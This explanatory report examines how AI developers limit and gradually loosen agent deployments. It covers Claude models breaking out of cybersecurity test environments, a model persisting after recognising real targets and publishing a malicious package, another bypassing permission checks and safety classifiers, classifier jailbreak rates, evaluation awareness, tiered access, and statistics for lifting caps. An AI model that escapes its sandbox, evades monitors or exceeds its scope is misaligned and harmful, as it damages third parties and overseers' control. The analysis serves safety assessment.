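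The company also found that its ordinary product safeguards, the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. Instructions are therefore worth having, although this result does not separate their effect from the software's. If an agent would otherwise break out in one run in 100, a hundredfold reduction would still leave a breakout in one run in 10,000.

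#### An internet connection nobody knew about

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had noticed.

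"No internet access" was therefore a limit only in the instructions, much like Lemkin's code freeze. Here the instruction was also false, which made things worse because Claude took the real systems it found to be part of the exercise.

The models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but that did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not. It published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installed such packages automatically. The model had no prior access to that company and did not know it existed, but it obtained the company's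 credentials because other software acted on its output. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It is somewhat encouraged that the newest model decided to stop, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its released products and believes would have blocked this behaviour.

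The break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500, so a small review would probably have missed them. A reviewer who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth break-in that the company's first search missed, carried out by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. Anthropic found no other incidents as serious as these four.

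#### When the connection was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The network did not confine the model to the simulated targets. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in such tests.

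That 21% rate is not comparable to Anthropic's one in 23,500, because Anthropic's figure covers every run in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. In many of those runs, Claude may have had no connection or no reason to look for one.

These were all cybersecurity tests, in which the developer or tester asks a model to break into something and switches off many of its safeguards. Ordinary work produces milder cases. In Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1, the model got around permission checks or safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million. It did so to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw it read files outside its sandbox, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

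#### The European Commission's response

On 2 August 2026, shortly after the first disclosures, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. In September, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the Commission was examining an earlier incident, from May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report.

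In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's break-ins, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said publicly that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

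The EU's AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the break-ins happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the Act extends. If the exemption applies, a developer could have to give the EU evidence about the limits on its released products but not about those on its test environments, where models run with fewer safeguards.

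### What a weakened sandbox can show

After these incidents, Anthropic tested whether its newer models would leave a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. It counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

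The risk that an agent leaves its sandbox during a task can be written as

chance that it finds an opening × chance that it uses an opening it finds.

Weakening the sandbox makes openings easy to find, so the test mostly measures how often a model leaves through an opening it finds. This makes the test good for comparing models, because each has the same opportunity to leave. Suppose an agent finds an opening in one task in 1,000. Over 100,000 tasks, a model that behaved as Mythos 5 did in the test would leave its sandbox about 39 times, and one that behaved as Mythos 5.2 did would leave about three times.

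The test provides little evidence about the first factor, which depends on both the real sandbox and the model's skill. Mythos 5.2 may well find more openings than earlier models. In another Anthropic test that Pogorelec describes, it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. An engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found that it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for new vulnerabilities. If a model became ten times as likely to find an opening, that would cancel most of the improvement from 39% to 3.1%.

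The second factor may also differ outside the test, because Mythos 5.2 often appears to notice when it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for offering little estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. A developer can therefore use the 3.1% figure as evidence that Mythos 5.2 is less inclined than Mythos 5 to exploit a gap, but it has to test the real sandbox separately, and again when it deploys a more skilful model there.

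## Weaker models and vetted users

A developer can also limit which model answers a request, or who may send one, without restricting the agent's speed or tools. These limits are common in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skills. A programmer who asks a model to find flaws in a web server may want to fix them or to break in, and the wording can be identical in either case.

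Developers can serve a weaker model in two main ways. With *rerouting*, software checks each request and sends suspicious ones to an older model, while the newest model answers the rest. With *selective ability reduction*, the developer trains the public model to be worse at one thing and keeps a stronger model for a few customers. Rerouting leaves most users unaffected, but it works only if the software recognises a dangerous request. A reduced model needs no such check, because it gives all its users, including honest ones, the same weaker help. Nobody can switch the missing ability back on, so the developer lifts this limit by offering people the stronger model.

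A developer limits the audience by checking who its customers are and what work they do, then placing them in tiers. Higher tiers permit more but require more proof.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI combined rerouting with identity checks when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent, on 5 February 2026. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached this level but could not rule it out.

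GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. In the most realistic test, a set of simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders to notice an attack and respond. In a separate test by the security company Irregular, the model completed none of the multi-stage attacks.

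OpenAI decided to treat the model as High. Paying ChatGPT customers could use it in the company's own applications, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full access through its API, which lets other companies' software call a model automatically and at scale. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and set up a four-step monitoring system.

1. A fast classifier decides whether a prompt or answer concerns cybersecurity.
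2. If it does, a slower model reads it and judges whether it is low-risk, high-risk but possibly legitimate, or harmful.
3. OpenAI may send a high-risk request to GPT-5.2, a less capable model.
4. Flags build up on the user's account, and OpenAI may then warn the user, restrict the account or ban it.

People who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity through a new programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to keep the model's advanced abilities. Everyone else who logged in had those abilities by default.

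Most of this scheme depends on the two classifiers. They determine which requests OpenAI reroutes, which accounts it investigates and who has to show identification. Only the model's refusals and the delay in opening the API would have worked without them.

#### How many attacks the classifiers miss

OpenAI tested the slower classifier on a deliberately difficult set of examples, including attacks that had got past an earlier version. The slower classifier caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous answers.

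OpenAI also paid people to attack this classifier. In 1,375 hours they found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeated it on all six assigned forbidden requests, or about one every 230 hours. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in only about ten hours. When its testers could try each forbidden request up to 200 times, they succeeded on about 78% of the requests. OpenAI observed that more skilled groups found jailbreaks faster, so the average time is a poor guide to how long a capable attacker would need.

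Someone who needs 200 tries will probably trigger some flags, which is why OpenAI watches whole accounts as well as single requests. But OpenAI acknowledges that an attacker may be able to split a campaign into many small steps that each look low-risk, and account monitoring may not catch this.

#### What false alarms cost

On the same difficult examples, only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers that the classifier flagged were high-risk or harmful. OpenAI chose this balance because it preferred false alarms to missed attacks.

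These percentages do not show how often the classifier is wrong in ordinary use, where requests are easier to judge but dangerous ones are much rarer. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cybersecurity requests are dangerous. If the classifier catches 78 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, 999 of its 1,077 flags, or about 93%, fall on harmless requests. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, the share is still 56%.

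Programmers began reporting false alarms soon after release. In the forum thread *Ask HN* (2026), a subscriber posted a log from 12 February in which GPT-5.2 had answered in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. The subscriber had received no notice and investigated because the service had become slower and felt different. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects similar reports from people working on login systems, network software and website cookies, and from one user who was only rearranging a program's interface. Rerouted users got a weaker model, slower answers and more refusals, and repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2.

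Vaughan (2026) found in July that such complaints came disproportionately from people working on security and infrastructure, so the limit fell most heavily on the defenders OpenAI wanted to help. The complaints don't show how many people the limit affected.

Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the current rules for the API, one user's suspicious activity can also cause an entire organisation to temporarily lose access to the models concerned, unless the organisation gives each user a separate identifier. OpenAI found that false alarms can delay the detection of real attackers by giving reviewers too much to read.

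A false alarm does less harm when the request is rerouted to a weaker model than when it is refused, because the user still gets an answer. A developer can therefore flag more requests. OpenAI now tells some users that a request needs extra checks and offers to retry it with a faster model that may be less capable, which at least lets them know why the answer has changed.

#### Was the older model weaker?

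Rerouting reduces danger only if the fallback model helps an attacker less. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.2 would help less, but Irregular's tests did not. The table compares GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before it answers.

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated networks | 80% | 47% |
| Irregular: attacks on networks | 86% | 100% |
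| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 80% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 53% | 53% |

Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a developer cannot assume that an older model is weaker at every dangerous task. GPT-5.2 may still have been the safer choice because, according to Vaughan, it refused more security requests. If so, much of the protection came from refusals, which a jailbreak might overcome, rather than from a lack of skill.

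### From an identity check to several tiers

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described the programme as a pilot. Individuals could verify their identity online, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask for an invitation. By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a publicly known flaw in a tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a program that exploits the flaw and offered to help detect vulnerable systems. For a user with trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the program but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialist model, agreed to run it.

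A security tester needs to attack live websites, but may do so only with the owner's permission. An identity check confirms who the customer is but doesn't show whether a particular website's owner has agreed. For that, OpenAI relies mainly on vetting the organisation, the customer's legal promises and monitoring.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more skilled. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI also trained for extra skill. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from all the leading models. A few days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its next flagship model, Astra, because the model had shown critical hacking abilities in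 safety tests.

OpenAI measured how often each option completed requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards. Under Daybreak Blue, which removes the classifiers that screen requests, it still completed only 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The general model's trained refusals therefore blocked nearly all of the most dangerous requests, and the classifiers added little. The classifiers probably matter more for everyday defensive work, which this test did not cover.

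OpenAI has since added a further level for its strongest specialist model.

| Access | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone | Nothing: the ordinary safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra as well, and use of GPT-5.6-Cyber |
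| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Organisations approved for this model | Use of GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the level above High, and accepts requests to it only from internet addresses the customer has registered. Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must log in with a physical security key. This makes it harder for an attacker to get around the vetting by taking over a trusted user's account.

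Identity checks make limits on each account harder to evade. The copiers who distilled Claude could easily replace a banned account, but a second convincing identity is harder to obtain than a second email address. OpenAI still lists among the remaining risks that an attacker could pass its vetting or that a banned user could return under another name.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and the missing comparison

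Anthropic tried selective ability reduction with Claude Opus 4.7, which it released to the public on 16 April 2026. During training, the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity abilities, that is, to weaken them while leaving the others intact. Anthropic also added classifiers that block high-risk requests and set up a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals who need fewer blocks.

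The published results do not show how well the reduction worked. In Anthropic's launch chart, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 73.8% for the previous model, Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had not released to the public, scored 83.1%. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, according to hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's tests (*Section 3*), so the two public models differed by about 11 tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

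A flat score might still mean that the attempt to weaken the model worked, since Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at most other things and might otherwise have improved at this too. But scores sometimes stall or fall without anyone intending it. Opus 4.7 also scored 4.4 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6 on a test of searching the web, an ability that Anthropic had no evident reason to weaken. To measure the reduction, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a version that had the same training except for the attempt to weaken it.

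A reduction like this may not last in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out six weeks after Opus 4.7, reports that the new model did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, but about equally well with them. The classifiers were therefore limiting an ability that had started to grow again.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July and was stronger still. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for cybersecurity, and its skill in that area probably came from general improvement. This is a problem for selective reduction, because a model that gets better at understanding code also gets better at finding weaknesses in it.

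However, a model's skills at different parts of an attack do not seem to improve together. Opus 5 got better at finding flaws but remained substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. This uneven improvement may be more useful to a developer than a general reduction in capability, since defenders often need only to find a flaw to repair it.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in the safeguards for Opus 5. Anyone may ask the model to look for flaws in source code, the form of a program that programmers read and edit. The classifiers block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that companies distribute, because attackers more often search those. A company can check its own software without applying for permission, but an attacker can also check any program whose source code is public.

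### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. The model could carry out long cyberattacks with little help. ITPro reported that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts.

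The argument for restricting Mythos Preview was that defenders could use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic also wanted time to improve its safeguards, which it planned to try on less capable models, beginning with Opus 4.7. It planned to eventually release models as strong as Mythos Preview broadly. Glasswing therefore tests the third premise of throttled release, that the limited period yields evidence or protection.

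The first users were mostly very large companies, including Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase, Google, Apple and Microsoft, according to techyes' *Anthropic claude opus 4 7 cybersecurity*. TensorFeed, a technology news site, counted about 12 vetted partners in a programme worth $100 million.

#### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Some early results were impressive. TensorFeed reported that Mozilla's developers patched 271 flaws in Firefox in a single release cycle. Everyone who updated the browser benefited, whether or not they had access to the model.

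Maintainers can fall behind on repairs when a model searches many programs for flaws at once. If the model finds 3,000 flaws and the maintainers can together repair 100 a month, they would need two and a half years to repair them all, even if the model found nothing more.

Maintainers would presumably deal with the most dangerous flaws first, so the danger should fall faster than the number of open flaws. But after seven months, 2,300 flaws would still be open to anyone else who found them.

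OpenAI has had a backlog of this kind. It found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could let an attacker gain wider permissions, and in August it was still working with partners and volunteers to report and repair them. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) states that "a vulnerability report does not protect an organization." OpenAI staff also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and Google fixed it.

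A model can find a flaw in hours, but a maintainer still has to confirm that it is real, write a fix that breaks nothing else and publish it. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the update, and attackers can keep exploiting the flaw against those that have not.

#### Who gets the head start

Critics object that a developer that vets its users also decides whose systems get protection first. Suzu Labs' *The Wall Around Claude 4.7 Does Not Extend to Dread* (2026) argues that "the wall is in the wrong place" and asks who should decide which defenders deserve access. Criminals on Dread, a dark-web forum, do not need Anthropic's approval. Suzu Labs is a security company with a commercial interest in wider access, but the objection does not depend on its motives.

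Large organisations find it easier to qualify. OpenAI's partners in August included Accenture, IBM, Cisco and PwC, and the company acknowledged in the same announcement that "too many defenders still lack access". Freelance researchers cannot apply for Daybreak Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026, and individuals can get only the lowest, Defense Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for the highest tier, Specialized Access, although existing Glasswing members can move into it without a new review for current models.

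Small organisations still gain something when a large one repairs software that both use. A dentist's office with an up-to-date browser gets the same patch as a bank. But nobody at a large company is likely to check the booking system a local programmer wrote for that office, and an attacker with a strong model could search thousands of such systems with little effort. The volunteers who maintain free software are in an especially awkward position because they may receive hundreds of reports from a model they have no permission to use.

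Both companies have tried to let more people benefit. OpenAI lets approved partners use its models on their customers' behalf, and it has offered its security agent free to selected open-source projects. Anthropic now includes Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, in all three of its tiers. An independent researcher who passes the checks can therefore use a stronger model than the one Anthropic gave a handful of companies six months earlier. This is some evidence that Anthropic used those six months to develop a workable way to admit more people. Its pause on general releases in November indicates that its safeguards for the general public were less developed.

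#### How long the lead lasts

A head start ends when attackers can use a comparable model, and a developer that restricts its own model does not control when that happens. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. TensorFeed cites a completed 32-step attack as the main evidence for OpenAI's competing security programme, which at the time ran on GPT-5.5 and its specialist version. If the two companies' results are comparable, Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was very short. After GPT-5.5's release, the defenders' head start depended on OpenAI's classifiers as well as Anthropic's list of partners.

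Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a more serious threat to the head start because they have no tiers and their users can remove the safeguards. In February, OpenAI expected many models with strong cybersecurity skills, some of them open-weight, to be widely available soon. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the strongest hosted ones. With an illustrative gap of six to nine months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027.

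Defenders of the restriction can fairly reply that a short lead is better than none. Repairs already made will still protect people after the lead is gone, and without the restriction attackers could have used Mythos Preview from the first day. But if repair is the slow step, keeping the model from the public for longer adds little. If maintainers have 3,000 flaws to repair and fix 100 a month, another three months would allow 300 more repairs. Doubling the number of people working on repairs could raise that to about 600, and their work would not depend on how soon someone published a comparable model.

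## What safe operation under limits shows about operation without them

Developers also use the time under a limit to learn about the system. After some weeks without an accident, they often treat the clean record as a reason to loosen the limit. How strong a reason it is depends on how long the record is, what the developer knew beforehand, and whether the system will do the same work in the same way once the limit is loosened.

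### The rule of three

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. After 300 failure-free trials, for example, the bound is about 1%. The rule works because a system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing n trials without a failure, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

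The bound is the highest failure rate that remains reasonably plausible, not an estimate of the actual rate. A system with no failures in 300 trials may be perfect, or it may fail once in every 500.

The rule also gives the number of trials without a failure needed to support a claim. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in about one in 23,500 of the test runs that Anthropic searched in July 2026. A tester would need about 70,000 runs without a break-in to show that a new model does so less often. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a self-driving car would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver.

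#### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah allowed Nolla Health to start a pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with an app, which costs at least $4.99 a month according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of the pilot. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the rule of three to a run with no errors.

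| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Bound on the error rate after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 3% |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Depends on how many cases the physician reviews |

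The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

The agreement target is looser than an error-free run because it allows five disagreements among the first 100 patients. With five disagreements, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be about 10%. Many disagreements may be harmless, since two dermatologists can reasonably prefer different creams.

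Treating 500 patients without a serious adverse event is only weak evidence that the AI is safe. If the AI caused one serious reaction in every 5,000 patients, it would have about a 90% chance of treating 500 without one, but it would cause about 20 reactions in 100,000 patients. In the first stage, a dangerous prescription would also have to get past two physicians. A first stage without injuries is therefore evidence about the AI and the physicians together, and only the agreement rate measures the AI's own decisions.

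Sampling alone would rarely catch an uncommon mistake in the third stage. If the AI wrote 10,000 prescriptions a month and one contained a serious mistake, a 10% sample would have about a one-in-ten chance of including it. The physician would probably learn of the mistake only from the patient's side effects.

Nolla chose acne because it considers the condition well understood and low risk. A bound of 0.6% may be good enough for mild creams, but it would be much too high for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. An earlier Utah pilot has an AI renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would give a bound of 1.2% per class. Counting by class prevents a long clean record with one type of drug from being treated as evidence about another.

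Nolla's 12-month contract with the state (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) provides for statistical validation. It lets Nolla share data for that purpose with the state or with outside auditors the state has vetted, so people who don't work for Nolla can check the record. The agreement is explicitly not an endorsement of Nolla's technology.

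#### Failures that nobody notices

The rule of three assumes that someone notices every failure. If the checks catch only a fraction d of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(d × n). For example, if reviewers recognise half of the AI's mistakes, 500 cases with no observed failures give a bound of 1.2% instead of 0.6%.

This correction may become more important for AI agents. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the UK's AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A developer with weaker monitors needs a longer clean record to support the same claim.

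### Adding what was known beforehand

The rule of three uses only the record of operation, so it gives the same bound for a program that engineers have checked line by line as for one nobody has examined. Earlier knowledge can greatly reduce the mileage required. Bishop and colleagues report that the 275 million miles fall to 69 million for an assessor already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the target.

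Their own method starts with P, the probability, judged before operation begins, that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. If it has such a fault, it fails at some unknown rate q per action. The chance that it gets through m actions without an accident is then

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^m.

This chance never falls below P, however large m becomes, because a system without faults never fails. After n clean actions, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of m more:

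[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + m)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

Nobody knows q, and an assessor may have no good reason to prefer one guess to another. Bishop and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest chance of future clean operation compatible with P and the record so far. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explain that this worst case puts all the probability on a single value of q, so the assessor only has to find the value that makes the second formula smallest.

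The assessor should worry most about a fault that is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear in the next stretch of operation. A common fault would probably have caused an accident already, and an extremely rare one is unlikely to cause an accident soon.

The invoice agent, capped at 50 actions a day, has completed 3,000 actions after 60 clean days. Suppose the company was 92% confident at the start that the agent had no serious fault, and now wants to know how likely a failure is in the next 15,000 actions. Given the clean record, a failure is most likely if the fault rate is about 1 in 8,150 actions.

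Suppose 80 of 1,000 such agents have this fault and the other 920 have none. About 55 of the faulty agents get through the first 3,000 actions, and about nine of those also get through the next 15,000. So 975 agents reach day 60 with a clean record, and 929 of them, or 95%, remain clean for the next 15,000 actions.

Bishop and colleagues call those 15,000 actions the *confidence horizon*, the amount of future operation for which past trouble-free operation supports a chosen level of confidence. Here it is five times the agent's past operation. They call this multiple k, and it depends only on the starting confidence and the confidence the company wants. The table gives the starting confidence needed for several values of k.

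| Future operation as a multiple of past operation (k) | To be 90% confident | To be 95% confident | To be 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The company was already 92% confident before the agent did anything, and 60 clean days raised that to 95%. If it had started at 50%, the same 60 days would support only 600 more actions at 95% confidence.

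The 95% figure also does not apply to a faulty agent. An agent that makes a serious error once in 10,000 actions would get through those 60 days about 74% of the time, and would then have about a 78% chance of making at least one in the next 15,000 actions. The company can be 95% confident only because it already had good reason to think its agent was not this faulty.

### What happens to the horizon when the system speeds up

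The confidence horizon is a number of actions, so a faster agent reaches it sooner. A horizon of 15,000 actions lasts 300 days at 50 actions a day, but only 15 days at 1,000 a day. A company that removes its cap after two clean months therefore has about two weeks of operation at full speed before its confidence falls below 95%.

If the agent stays clean for those 15 days, its record grows to 18,000 actions and supports another 90,000 actions, or 90 days at full speed. Bishop and colleagues call this *bootstrapping* confidence, because each clean period justifies allowing more actions in the next.

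Raising the cap in steps avoids such a short horizon. Suppose the company first allows 200 actions a day, which the existing record supports for 75 days. After 30 clean days at that rate, the agent has completed 9,000 actions in total, which support 45,000 more. The company can then allow 1,000 a day with a horizon of 45 days, three times as long as if it had removed the cap in one step.

Many developers expand steadily, adding customers or copies of a system every week. The total amount of operation then grows with the square of time, since each week there are more copies and all of them have been running for longer. To reach k + 1 times its past total, the fleet needs √(k + 1) times as long. The horizon is therefore

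(√(k + 1) − 1) × the time elapsed so far.

With k = 5, the multiplier is about 1.45. If the company adds one copy of its agent every day, and each copy performs 50 actions a day, the copies complete about 90,000 actions in 60 days. A clean record would then support growth at the same rate for another 87 days. The multiplier does not depend on how many copies the company adds each day, if that number stays constant.

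The horizon shortens when a fleet suddenly starts growing faster. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a manufacturer has expanded its fleet steadily for five years without an accident and has a horizon of 7.2 years. When it quadruples production, the horizon falls to 4.5 years and takes about three more years to recover. In another example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts its horizon to about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

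Rushby and colleagues suggest that aviation regulators already reason this way informally. A new type of aircraft might make 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by 2014. No test programme could support a claim about that many flights, but regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few of the aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six. Rushby and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and propose asking certifiers whether they find it plausible.

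### Where the starting confidence comes from

Aircraft software is developed to a long list of standards, and Rushby and colleagues treat compliance with them as the source of the starting confidence. AI developers have much less basis for such confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider it plausible that very simple systems have a substantial chance of having no faults, but they generally don't consider this plausible for the complex, machine-learned software that controls a self-driving car. Language models are more complex still, and nobody believes that they never make serious mistakes.

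Bishop and colleagues describe a weaker assumption for such systems, which is that the failure rate is probably below some very small bound, rather than that it may be zero. If the bound is 1 in 10 million, the agent has at most a 0.15% chance of a serious error in 15,000 actions, so the earlier arithmetic still roughly holds. If the bound is 1 in 100,000, that chance could be as high as 14%, and the company could not reach 95% confidence at all.

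The company would therefore need to be 92% confident, before the agent starts work, that the agent's error rate is near one in ten million, and if it could show this, it would have little need for a cap.

This sort of confidence can be misplaced even after expensive engineering. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

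The method is more promising for the limit than for the model. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when a car approaches a fixed obstacle too quickly, might have a high chance of being free of faults if it operates in a simple environment. A database's permission check is similar. Engineers can inspect it before use, and a long period without an unauthorised change then adds to their confidence. But that period is weak evidence if the agent never attempted a forbidden change, so the company should also count the attempts that the database refused.

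### Changing permissions, users or tasks

The calculations so far assume that the system will keep doing the same work. Bishop and colleagues warn, for example, against using summer driving to predict performance in winter. Lifting a throttle often changes the work more than the season does.

Suppose that on day 61 the company also lets its invoice agent issue refunds. Refunds make up 1% of the agent's actions, and it gets one in ten badly wrong. Over the next 15,000 actions, it handles 150 refunds and makes 15 serious errors. The 3,000 earlier actions really were clean, but they included no refunds.

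Raising a cap on volume changes less, provided that the higher cap does not attract new uses.

Safe operation in one setting can provide some evidence of safety in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much it provides for a self-driving car that has operated safely in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The paper's unit of experience is the scenario, a short sequence of events on the road.

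They began with 80% confidence that the car's failure rate in each season was at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. They also assumed a 90% chance that the car was no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, because difficult conditions made up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. They then asked how confident an assessor could be, in the worst case, that the summer failure rate was at most 1 in 1,000.

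After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter driving, the figure was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raised it to about 89.9%, as much as roughly 120 more summer scenarios would have. Further winter driving would have added less and less, because the assessor's assumptions limit how far winter evidence can raise the figure.

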